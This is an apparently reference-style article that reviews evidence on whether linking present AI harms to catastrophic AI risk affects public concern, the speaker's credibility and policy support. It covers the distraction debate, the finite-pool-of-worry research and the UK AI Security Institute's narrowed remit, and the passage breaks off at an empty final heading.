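# Linking present-day AI harms to catastrophic AI risk: effects on public concern, credibility and policy support

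## What it means to link a present AI harm to a catastrophic risk

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) range from harms it already causes, such as deepfake pornography, lost jobs and chatbots that hurt their users, to a future disaster in which AI systems kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Some campaigners link the two in a single message, hoping that a harm people can already see will make the larger danger feel near and lead them to support rules strict enough to prevent it. Whether this works is still unclear, partly because in most experiments one group of participants reads about present harms, another reads about extinction, and nobody reads a text that connects the two.

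A *present-day harm* is damage that AI systems already do, or that wide reporting attributes to them. *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, so an AI-designed pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential. Researchers often blur the last two terms. For example, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) uses both for the same set of news headlines. The term "AI safety" is also ambiguous. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), people often define the field as dealing mainly or only with catastrophes from future systems, but a parent who hears the term may well think of the chatbot on a child's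 phone.

A *linked message* names a present-day harm, names a catastrophic risk and states how the two are connected.

### Why a distant risk may draw little concern

*Psychological distance* is how far away an event feels in time, place, social closeness and likelihood. *Anxiety and Worry about Six Categories of Climate Change Impacts* credits this idea to the psychologists Trope and Liberman. It is part of construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly, as *Climate Change From a Distance* explains. People picture closer events more concretely, so they engage with them more easily. Extinction by AI would happen everywhere, so it is not distant in place. But it lies in the future, many people think it is improbable, and it would strike everyone at once, so there is no particular person to picture. No one has lived through an AI takeover either,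 and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) stresses that people engage less with information they cannot connect to their own lives.

The same paper describes two other barriers that have little to do with distance. People avoid reminders of death, and they underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI that rapidly improves itself feels unreal. A linked message might make the risk feel closer without removing either barrier, since the speaker still has to mention mass death.

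Researchers also disagree about how much effect closeness has on its own. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* reports little evidence that reducing distance alone changes environmental behaviour, and says that many of the supporting findings are correlational. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Soliman and colleagues in which making climate change feel imminent changed behaviour only when combined with a message about social norms.

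With AI, making a danger sound closer may also make it less believable. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave US adults a forecast that AI able to replace human workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that worry about job loss rose modestly when the researchers pooled the three dates, but that 2060 was the only single date that raised it significantly. The researchers suggest that people may have found that forecast more credible.

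Present-day harms can feel distant, and future ones can feel concrete. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* reports that Poles in a representative survey rated the risk from AI higher for other people than for themselves, so job loss can seem like someone else's problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a specific catastrophe is easier to imagine than harm that builds up over many ordinary conversations with a chatbot. In a study described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid*, the most compelling story was a hypothetical one about a single identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, while the competing stories came from real news reports. A communicator may therefore be able to make a catastrophe concrete without citing a present harm.

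### Five kinds of connection

A speaker can connect a present harm to a catastrophe in at least five ways. This classification is original to this reference and does not assess how strong each kind of connection is as an argument.

One way to link a present harm to a catastrophe is to show that the same capability could do damage on a larger scale. Someone who can fake a classmate's face and voice today could, with better tools, fake a general's orders during a military crisis. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes a broader link, in which the social and political damage from existing AI makes other existential dangers worse, even without a rogue superintelligence. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and describes smaller harms that accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. On that account, deepfakes are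 already an early part of the catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, instead thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, and a listener who shares that view may not see how fake videos could add up to one.

**A present harm and a catastrophic risk may involve the same technical failure.** For example, a parent who learns that developers cannot reliably make a companion chatbot safe for a child may ask what that means for much stronger systems. This inference has some expert support. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that solving safety problems in present-day systems could help with existential safety. It also warns that techniques that work on today's systems may fail on more powerful ones and leave people with a false sense of security. Fixing the chatbot would therefore not show that developers can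 make stronger systems safe.

**Same cause.** The speaker blames both the present harm and the catastrophic risk on competition and weak oversight. In this account, employers replace staff with AI because their rivals do, and developers release powerful systems early for the same reason. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) makes this kind of argument. Its preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions, "then in most jobs and decision-making roles", with power passing to unaccountable institutions and their machines. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Pause AI, which suggests that an argument about a shared cause can unite a very mixed group of public figures and organizations, but doesn't show how the wider public responds to it.

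**Same remedy.** Whatever the causes, one rule might help with both problems. The declaration calls for safety tests on chatbots before release and for independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them. The philosopher Huw Price makes the general case in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023): responsible regulation has to deal with short-term and long-term risks alike, and a joined-up approach wastes less effort. Campaigners can use this connection with people who do not accept their forecasts. PauseAI US welcomes anyone who worries about AI for whatever reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions, as its organising director Felix de Simone explains in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

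In a **side-by-side mention**, a speaker lists deepfakes, layoffs and extinction together without saying how they are connected. The audience has to work out the connection, so this is not strictly a linked message. It still matters because campaign texts often take this form and because it is a useful comparison for an experiment.

### One message in three versions

The sample below, invented for illustration, uses the chatbot case and the "same technical failure" connection.

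| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Present harm only | Companion chatbots have encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and the companies behind them cannot reliably stop it. The government should require independent safety tests before release. |
| Catastrophe only | AI companies are racing to build systems more capable than any person, and losing control of one could kill people on a vast scale. The government should require independent safety tests before release. |
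| Linked | Companion chatbots have encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and the companies behind them cannot reliably stop it. AI companies are racing to build systems more capable than any person, and losing control of one could kill people on a vast scale. Developers train both with similar methods, so the failure to control a chatbot is a warning about the stronger system. The government should require independent safety tests before release. |

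All three versions end with the same request, so any difference in support for it would have to come from the reasons given. Comparing the linked version with the catastrophe-only version would show the combined effect of the chatbot case and the connecting sentence. To isolate the effect of the connection, a researcher would delete the sentence that begins "Developers train both" and test the remaining message, which presents the chatbot case and the catastrophic risk side by side. The linked version is also about twice as long as the others, so its length might affect responses.

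Hoes and Gilardi's experiments correspond to the first two rows of the table. Their participants saw headlines about either existential risks or immediate ones, but not both.

### What studies measure

A message can succeed or fail in several ways. *Concern* is how much a risk troubles someone. *Belief* is whether the person thinks the risk is real, which can be divided into separate questions. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI could cause a given harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. They separated these questions after realising that their first measure might mix likelihood with impact. *Policy support* is agreement with a particular rule or restriction, and *action* is what people do, from signing a petition to voting.

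*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, which can differ greatly from how much concern they express when asked about it directly. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet people who name important problems unprompted put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) found a similar pattern when it asked British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. An estimated 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

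The best evidence that these outcomes can come apart is about climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, and a different one came out ahead on each of three outcomes:

- Reducing psychological distance did most for belief, which rose 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.
- Writing a letter to a member of a future generation did most for policy support, which rose 2.6 points.
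- Inducing negative emotion did most for willingness to share information on social media, which rose by 12.1%.

The fourth outcome was effort on a tedious number-screening task that paid for real trees. No intervention increased it, and the three most effective interventions above all appeared to reduce it. Length may explain part of that drop, since the interventions that lowered tree planting were also the longest. When the researchers adjusted for length, five other interventions raised planting, though some of the negative effects remained. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* treats the study as support for reducing distance, which fits the results on belief and policy support but not the result on effort.

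Each outcome has its own obstacle. People can believe in a danger without worrying much about it. *Effective AI Outreach* cites an older US survey in which 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, while fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in daily life. People can also worry without wanting a law. Menon and Zhang's forecasts left support for retraining programmes and a universal basic income essentially unchanged. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, and rarely connected the threat to political action. Salience is relative, so concern about AI can rise without moving up the ranking if concern about prices or war rises as well.

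Several measures sometimes rise together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion on AI extinction at Harvard. People also became more confident in their estimates and gave the issue higher priority. But the audience had chosen to attend, the event was about catastrophe rather than a link to present harms, and all three measures were survey answers.

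### Two opposed predictions

Supporters of linking predict that it makes the larger risk concrete. Their model is the climate movement, which tied traffic pollution to global warming. Transformer claims this helped make a planetary problem tangible, but its article doesn't measure the effect. AI campaigners have yet to make such a link successfully. In a Waging Nonviolence (2025) essay, a member of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, described AI protests as scattered, local and aimed at specific harms rather than larger systemic risks. If the supporters are right, the linked version of the chatbot message should produce more belief in catastrophic risk, and more concern about it, than the catastrophe-only version.

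The opposing prediction is that the link makes the speaker look opportunistic. A listener may believe everything said about the teenagers and still resent the use of their suffering to support a speculative claim. Some listeners will already be suspicious, because critics have long charged that talk of extinction diverts attention from demonstrated harms and serves technology companies' interests. A weak claim about the present could also discredit a stronger one about the future. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would bring in people with a bad understanding of the situation, and gave the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. If this prediction is right, listeners should trust the speaker less after hearing the linked version than after hearing the present-harm version, and might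 even be less likely to support the safety tests.

Linking a present AI harm to a catastrophic risk could raise an audience's concern about catastrophe and also lead some listeners to stop trusting the speaker. A researcher who measured only concern might record a success and miss the loss of trust.

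## Does hearing about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings question the speaker's motives and also argue that hearing about extinction makes people pay less attention to the damage AI already does. This second claim, the *distraction hypothesis*, matters to anyone writing a linked message because, if true, mentioning catastrophe could weaken the concern about deepfakes or chatbots that the message relies on. Almost all the evidence is about the effects of discussing extinction by itself, not of connecting it to a present harm.

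### The case against doomsday talk

In May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. The best-known statement of this view appeared the following month in a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argues that the image of an all-powerful machine pushes countries to race for AI, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate while other communities go unheard. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), the editors ask for events such as the UK's AI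 summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them.

Both reasons are about firms and governments. They could be true even if ordinary readers worry no less about biased algorithms after reading about extinction, so an experiment on ordinary readers cannot settle the argument with *Nature*.

In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists argue that predictions of distant disaster do the public a disservice by drawing its focus away from present risks. A peer-reviewed paper, *AI and the falling sky*, likewise argues that the headline-grabbing nature of existential risk diverts attention from immediate threats, such as the unfair distribution of AI's risks and benefits. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna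 and Bender call wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat.

Part of the case for focusing on present harms is about priorities and doesn't depend on whether talk of extinction distracts people. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and says that work on tangible problems would reduce the risk anyway. Someone who accepts that has a reason to talk about present harms first.

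*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype distracts from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and this made people more worried about existential risk. It also challenges the assumption that more investment would necessarily stop people from addressing current harms.

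In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price answers the editorial by arguing that the worse a potential failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion, so Price thinks that people who want to dismiss the risk carry a much heavier burden of proof than those who want to take it seriously. He considers the editors' dismissal "little short of reckless", given that leading scientists in the field share the concern.

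One objection is that this principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that experts' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far from tiny. He also accepts that people have to choose how to spend limited time and money. His argument is therefore about what deserves attention, and it doesn't settle whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another.

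### The finite pool of worry

The usual psychological explanation for distraction is the *finite pool of worry*, the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, describes the experiment that researchers most often cite for it. Hansen, Marx and Weber asked Argentine farmers to make planting decisions in two scenarios and to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about politics, weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. The second scenario added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. Worry about climate rose and worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed.

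The farmers' result fits the theory, but the farmers answered the same questions twice, and the repetition could explain some of the fall between their first and second answers. Weber's other examples are even weaker evidence. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009, and she links this to the financial crisis, but much else changed over those 18 months.

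The COVID-19 pandemic was a much bigger test, because a frightening new threat arrived almost everywhere at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

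The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" did fall, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. Attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. They suggest that attention may be finite even if worry is not. Their early version of the analysis, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), found that worry about climate change rose in people whose worry about COVID-19 rose.

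War gives a similar picture, with one important exception:

- Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had completely changed their lives, the odds of high concern about climate-related weather were 2.35 times the odds among people who reported relatively little impact. This was a single survey, so it can't show that the war caused the difference.
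- *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compared surveys across the European Union from just before the 2022 invasion and from later that year. Fear of climate change rose in 19 member states.
- An experiment by Genschel and colleagues, which Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe, found the opposite for policy. Europeans who read a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than people who read about climate alone.

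Genschel's result gives campaigners the most reason to worry, because it measures policy support and shows that raising a second danger lowered it. A linked AI message might avoid this problem, since both of its dangers come from the same technology and one law could address both, whereas a climate law does nothing to stop an invasion. Still, raising a second danger could reduce policy support even if people remain just as worried about the first.

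The finite pool of worry theory is also hard to apply to AI because it usually describes an immediate threat reducing concern about a distant one, as when a recession reduces concern about climate change. The distraction hypothesis assumes the reverse, that a remote and disputed danger reduces concern about harms people can already see. Extinction may be dramatic enough to do that. But if the theory holds for AI at all, a message about present harms is more likely to reduce concern about catastrophe, which campaigners who link the two are trying to increase.

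### The experiments on AI headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 US participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from the UK, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 from the US. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and let nobody take part twice. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology, but people who sign up for paid surveys may differ from the wider public in other ways.

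Each study had four groups. Three read five headlines with short opening texts, and the control group read nothing. The first group's headlines were all about existential threats, the second's were about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. The article's appendix gives the wording.

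Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated the extent to which AI could cause each outcome, on a scale of 1 to 5. In Study 2 they instead rated each outcome's likelihood and significance on separate scales of 1 to 10, and in Study 3 they used all three measures. Each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in the first two studies and all of the statements in Study 3. Answers about existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters, which suggests people were not just expressing one general feeling about AI.

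The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The intervals are approximations calculated from the coefficients and P values that Hoes and Gilardi published. Where the published P value is 0.00, the table gives the widest interval consistent with it. The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses tested, because testing dozens of them will produce some apparent effects by chance.

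| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.08 to +0.48 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | +0.08 to +0.42 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | +0.01 to +0.61 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.05 to +0.31 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | +0.02 to +0.22 | 0.22 |
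| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | −0.11 to +0.39 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.03 to +0.69 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | −0.18 to +0.32 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would be significant | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | −0.18 to +0.40 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven results for immediate harms are positive, but only the one from Study 1 remains statistically significant after the adjustment. The seventh is negative and large. Hoes and Gilardi conclude from these results that they found no consistent sign of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the title of their article. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not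 automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

The same press release says that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. The participants actually said that immediate harms were more likely and more within AI's abilities, which is unsurprising because many of these harms are already happening. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally.

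### What the present-harm headlines did

For linking, it would be more useful to know the reverse effect, whether reading about discrimination or misinformation changed what people thought about catastrophe. The experiments collected the data needed to test this, but the article gives regression results only for the existential-risk headlines. It plots the average ratings for all four groups in Study 3 but doesn't state how much the present-harm headlines changed ratings of existential risk.

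The effect may not work the same way in both directions. Extinction headlines may leave concern about bias unchanged because bias is familiar and people have already made up their minds about it. Fewer people have a settled opinion on extinction, so a story about present harms could plausibly raise or lower concern about it. The story might make AI in general seem more dangerous, or it might persuade readers that the real problem is biased software and extinction is science fiction.

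Hoes and Gilardi have publicly archived their data and code, so another researcher could calculate the missing effect without running a new survey. The result would still describe people who read only about present harms.

### How much distraction could the experiments have missed?

Study 3 found no significant fall in concern about immediate harm, but its intervals only rule out falls of more than about 0.1 points on the ten-point scale in ratings of whether AI could cause such harm, and of more than about 0.2 points in ratings of how likely or significant it would be. A fall of 0.2 points would result if one person in ten lowered their answer by two points and everyone else's stayed the same. The experiment could have missed an effect of that size, but it would probably have detected a much bigger one.

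Study 2 makes this less reassuring. Its existential-risk headlines lowered the perceived significance of immediate harms by 0.42 points, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Study 3 found a small rise instead. Although Study 3 was larger overall, its estimate on this question is about as uncertain as Study 2's, so there is no strong statistical reason to believe one and ignore the other. The two estimates also differ by more than chance would usually produce. This might be because half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American, or because the measure changed from one statement to several. A simple average of the two gives a fall of about 0.15 points, but is also consistent with a true fall of a third of a point.

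If the fall in Study 2 was real, contrast might explain it. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may still think biased hiring software is common, or even becoming more common, but consider it less serious by comparison. Study 2 fits this explanation, because perceived likelihood rose while perceived significance fell. But it is only one study, and after adjustment the rise in likelihood was well within what chance could produce.

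The upper limit of the scale could also hide some declines in concern. Someone whose concern is above the level that 10 represents will choose 10 before reading the headlines and may choose it again after becoming slightly less concerned. This probably was not common. Ratings of immediate harm rose in Study 1, so many people must have started below 10, and the fall in Study 2 shows that the questions could register a decline.

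A more serious weakness is that all three questions measure people's beliefs about the risk, not how worried they are. A person could give the same answers before and after reading about extinction and still lose interest in biased hiring software. The finite pool of worry is a theory about emotion, and the Argentine farmers did rate their worry. So the experiments show that extinction headlines do not reliably change people's beliefs about present harms, but they don't test the theory's central claim.

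#### Ratings and rankings

Separate ratings may also miss a trade-off, because a participant can give both extinction and deepfakes a nine. A government deciding which bill to pass first has to prioritize, as does a voter choosing between candidates. Researchers can require a similar choice by asking people to rank the risks or divide a fixed budget between them.

Some of the clearest evidence that worries compete comes from questions that ask people to choose or rank the issues that matter most. Grist (2010) describes a study in which Californians were less likely to choose the environment as the most important policy issue when unemployment in their county rose. It adds that polls asking people to rank their concerns tend to find the same trade-off between money and the environment. However, rankings can exaggerate the trade-off, because one issue can move up only if another moves down.

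Hoes and Gilardi included ranking questions in their first two studies, and asked about the importance of other issues facing society. They also asked whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, whether they supported AI regulation. They don't discuss these results in their article because it focuses on the three measures in the table. The archived data could be a starting point for finding out whether extinction headlines lower the priority people give to present harms.

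Action can also fall while concern stays the same. Weber describes a *single action bias*, in which people who take one step to reduce a risk feel relieved and take no others. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, although doing more than one of these things might have protected them better. Someone who signs a petition against superintelligence might similarly feel that they have dealt with AI and skip the next campaign about deepfakes. Ratings of concern about deepfakes would not reveal this form of distraction. This is speculation, since the experiments on AI have not shown it.

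#### A few headlines and a direct question

The participants read five headlines and then answered a survey. The critics worry about months of coverage in which stories about extinction take up space that might have gone to stories about wrongful arrests. Readers who never see stories about wrongful arrests may gradually stop thinking about them. The experiment cannot reproduce this, because the survey itself brings up immediate harms and asks for an opinion. During the pandemic, attention fell while worry held steady, and a loss of attention is hard to detect with a survey that directs everyone's attention to the harm.

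A smaller problem is that the control group read nothing, so a difference between it and another group could come from what the headlines said or from having spent a minute reading about AI. Reading about AI at all might account for part of the rise in concern about immediate harms. The group that read about AI's benefits would be a better comparison, and a group that read neutral AI news would be better still.

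The critics still have to show that talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, and the most direct test so far mostly found small increases in concern. A writer can reasonably conclude that a few sentences about catastrophe are unlikely to make readers believe that present harms are much less real or less likely. It is much less certain that those readers will still put present harms first when they have to choose.

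### Has anyone repeated the test?

Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared in April 2025, but its last experiment took place in June 2024. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), a review, says it is still contested whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms. It cites Hoes and Gilardi as evidence against distraction in individuals, but also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms. The review treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unresolved, and an experiment on individual readers could not have resolved it.

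A later study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, involved much more exposure to the topic than five headlines. It matched the answers of 89 people from before and after the Harvard discussion of extinction described earlier. But the survey had no questions about present harms such as deepfakes or job losses, so it could not show whether a large rise in concern about extinction reduced concern about them.

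It is unclear whether the 2024 results would hold after the AI incidents of summer 2026. Evensen and colleagues suggest that concern about climate change survived the pandemic because the issue had become a permanent worry for many people, and that opinions settle as an issue becomes familiar. Present-day AI harms have had less time to become familiar. If alarming news has since made catastrophe seem more plausible, extinction headlines might now compete with present harms for people's concern more than they did in 2024. The same news might instead have made people more concerned about both. A new experiment could distinguish these possibilities by repeating the original questions, adding a ranking, and giving one group a message that connects the two risks.

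## Does talk of catastrophe draw institutions away from present harms?

A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, and Hoes and Gilardi's results mostly fit that. Institutions face tighter limits, since an editor has one front page, a foundation has one annual budget and a legislature has a few months to pass bills. Time that a committee spends on extinction leaves less for biased hiring software, even if every member cares about bias as much as before. Surveys of readers cannot measure that loss, so the evidence has to come from news coverage, grants and laws. The existing evidence concerns talk of catastrophe in general, not messages that link it to a present harm.

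These limits can also change. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp rise in news coverage of AI. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles on AI one year and 300 the next, and the number about present harms doubles from 60 to 120. Their share of the coverage has still fallen from 60% to 40%, so critics could fairly say that present harms have lost ground to other AI topics. But critics could not use the newspaper's archive to show the stronger claim that it would have run more than 120 articles about present harms if nobody had been talking about extinction.

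### The critics' strongest case

The most persuasive version of the criticism is about who sets the agenda, and it does not depend on how worried people are or what motivates them. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that prominent warnings about extinction, amplified by English-language media in 2023, shaped the UK's AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima process, a G7 initiative on AI governance. Both gave priority to speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety. Because these meetings influence what other governments discuss, harms missing from their agendas become easier to neglect elsewhere. The researchers call the gap between documented harms and the risks policymakers discuss a "visibility gap".

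The argument is stronger because the communities that AI systems harm most have little say in how governments regulate those systems. If policy discussions leave out present harms, there may be nobody there to raise them. Some harms are also hard for institutions to notice, because a biased output can look trivial in one conversation but add up to widespread discrimination over millions of them.

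Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 academic papers to show what the agendas left out, and sorted the risks and harms in them into 14 categories. The review is good evidence that researchers had documented a wide range of harms by 2023, but it did not measure how much time officials gave to each risk. The summit's roundtables on risk do support the critics, since three of the four dealt with subjects related to existential risk and the other dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better places to deal with bias and job losses, which is a reasonable answer if those processes do deal with them.

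### The UK institute that dropped bias

In late 2023 the UK government said its new AI Safety Institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. An early plan for the institute included a team on societal impacts. Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the UK's AI Safety Summit, told MPs that he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

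On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Under its new remit, set out in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute had originally covered both catastrophic risks and present harms such as bias, so at first sight the change is what the critics predicted.

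Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected in LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, citing its work on AI assurance and a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That scheme dated from 2023, so the government had not created it to take over the AI Security Institute's work. It provided just over £465,000, according to the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The AI Security Institute received £240 million, roughly 500 times as much, in the 2025 spending settlement reported in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The comparison exaggerates the difference,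 because the £240 million pays for a whole directorate and the challenge was a small grant competition, but it still gives some support to Birtwistle's concern.

The government kept the risks it saw as security matters in the new remit, though, whether or not they had already happened. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work on present harms such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Some people who worried about advanced AI were unhappy too. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", since "security" suggests an attacker, while "safety" also covers a system that fails by itself. Kyle's statement did mention risks from the models themselves.

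Fear of extinction is also unlikely to have caused the change. The government gave national security, crime and economic growth as its reasons, and Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's message with American calls to be less risk-averse about AI. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but he cited no evidence. Some research on social effects also continued, and in October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still featured a large study of AI persuasion.

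According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the institute had about 100 staff and £360 million of public money by 2026, and was one of the world's best-funded government efforts to investigate potentially catastrophic risks. Critics can therefore point to a powerful institution that kept working on catastrophic risks and dropped bias. But this case doesn't show that work on catastrophic risks displaced work on bias, or that the money would have gone to work on bias if the institute had never existed.

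### The argument as premises

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects on investment, public debate and lawmaking. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether the effect would distract anyone.

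| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose sharply | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not established |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and argue for self-regulation | They are prominent, but academics and civil society also take part | More likely the result of their existing power | Lobbying for self-regulation could |
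| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | To some extent, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

The authors also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They accept that there could be some trade-offs. For instance, a person worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, which someone worried about existential risk might consider ineffective. Overall, they find the argument "largely unsupported". One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

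The paper makes a good case that executives had political influence long before anyone talked about AI extinction. Its evidence on how companies frame the debate is weaker. It cites a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, but a company could do that and still prefer to talk about distant dangers in public.

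The evidence on politicians comes largely from California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. His decisions show which bills he was willing to sign, but legislators had already spent time on the bill he vetoed, and the critics object to that use of time.

"Largely unsupported" also means only that the critics have not proved their case. The paper's own case that distraction doesn't happen relies heavily on a set of figures from 2023.

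### What the 2023 figures showed

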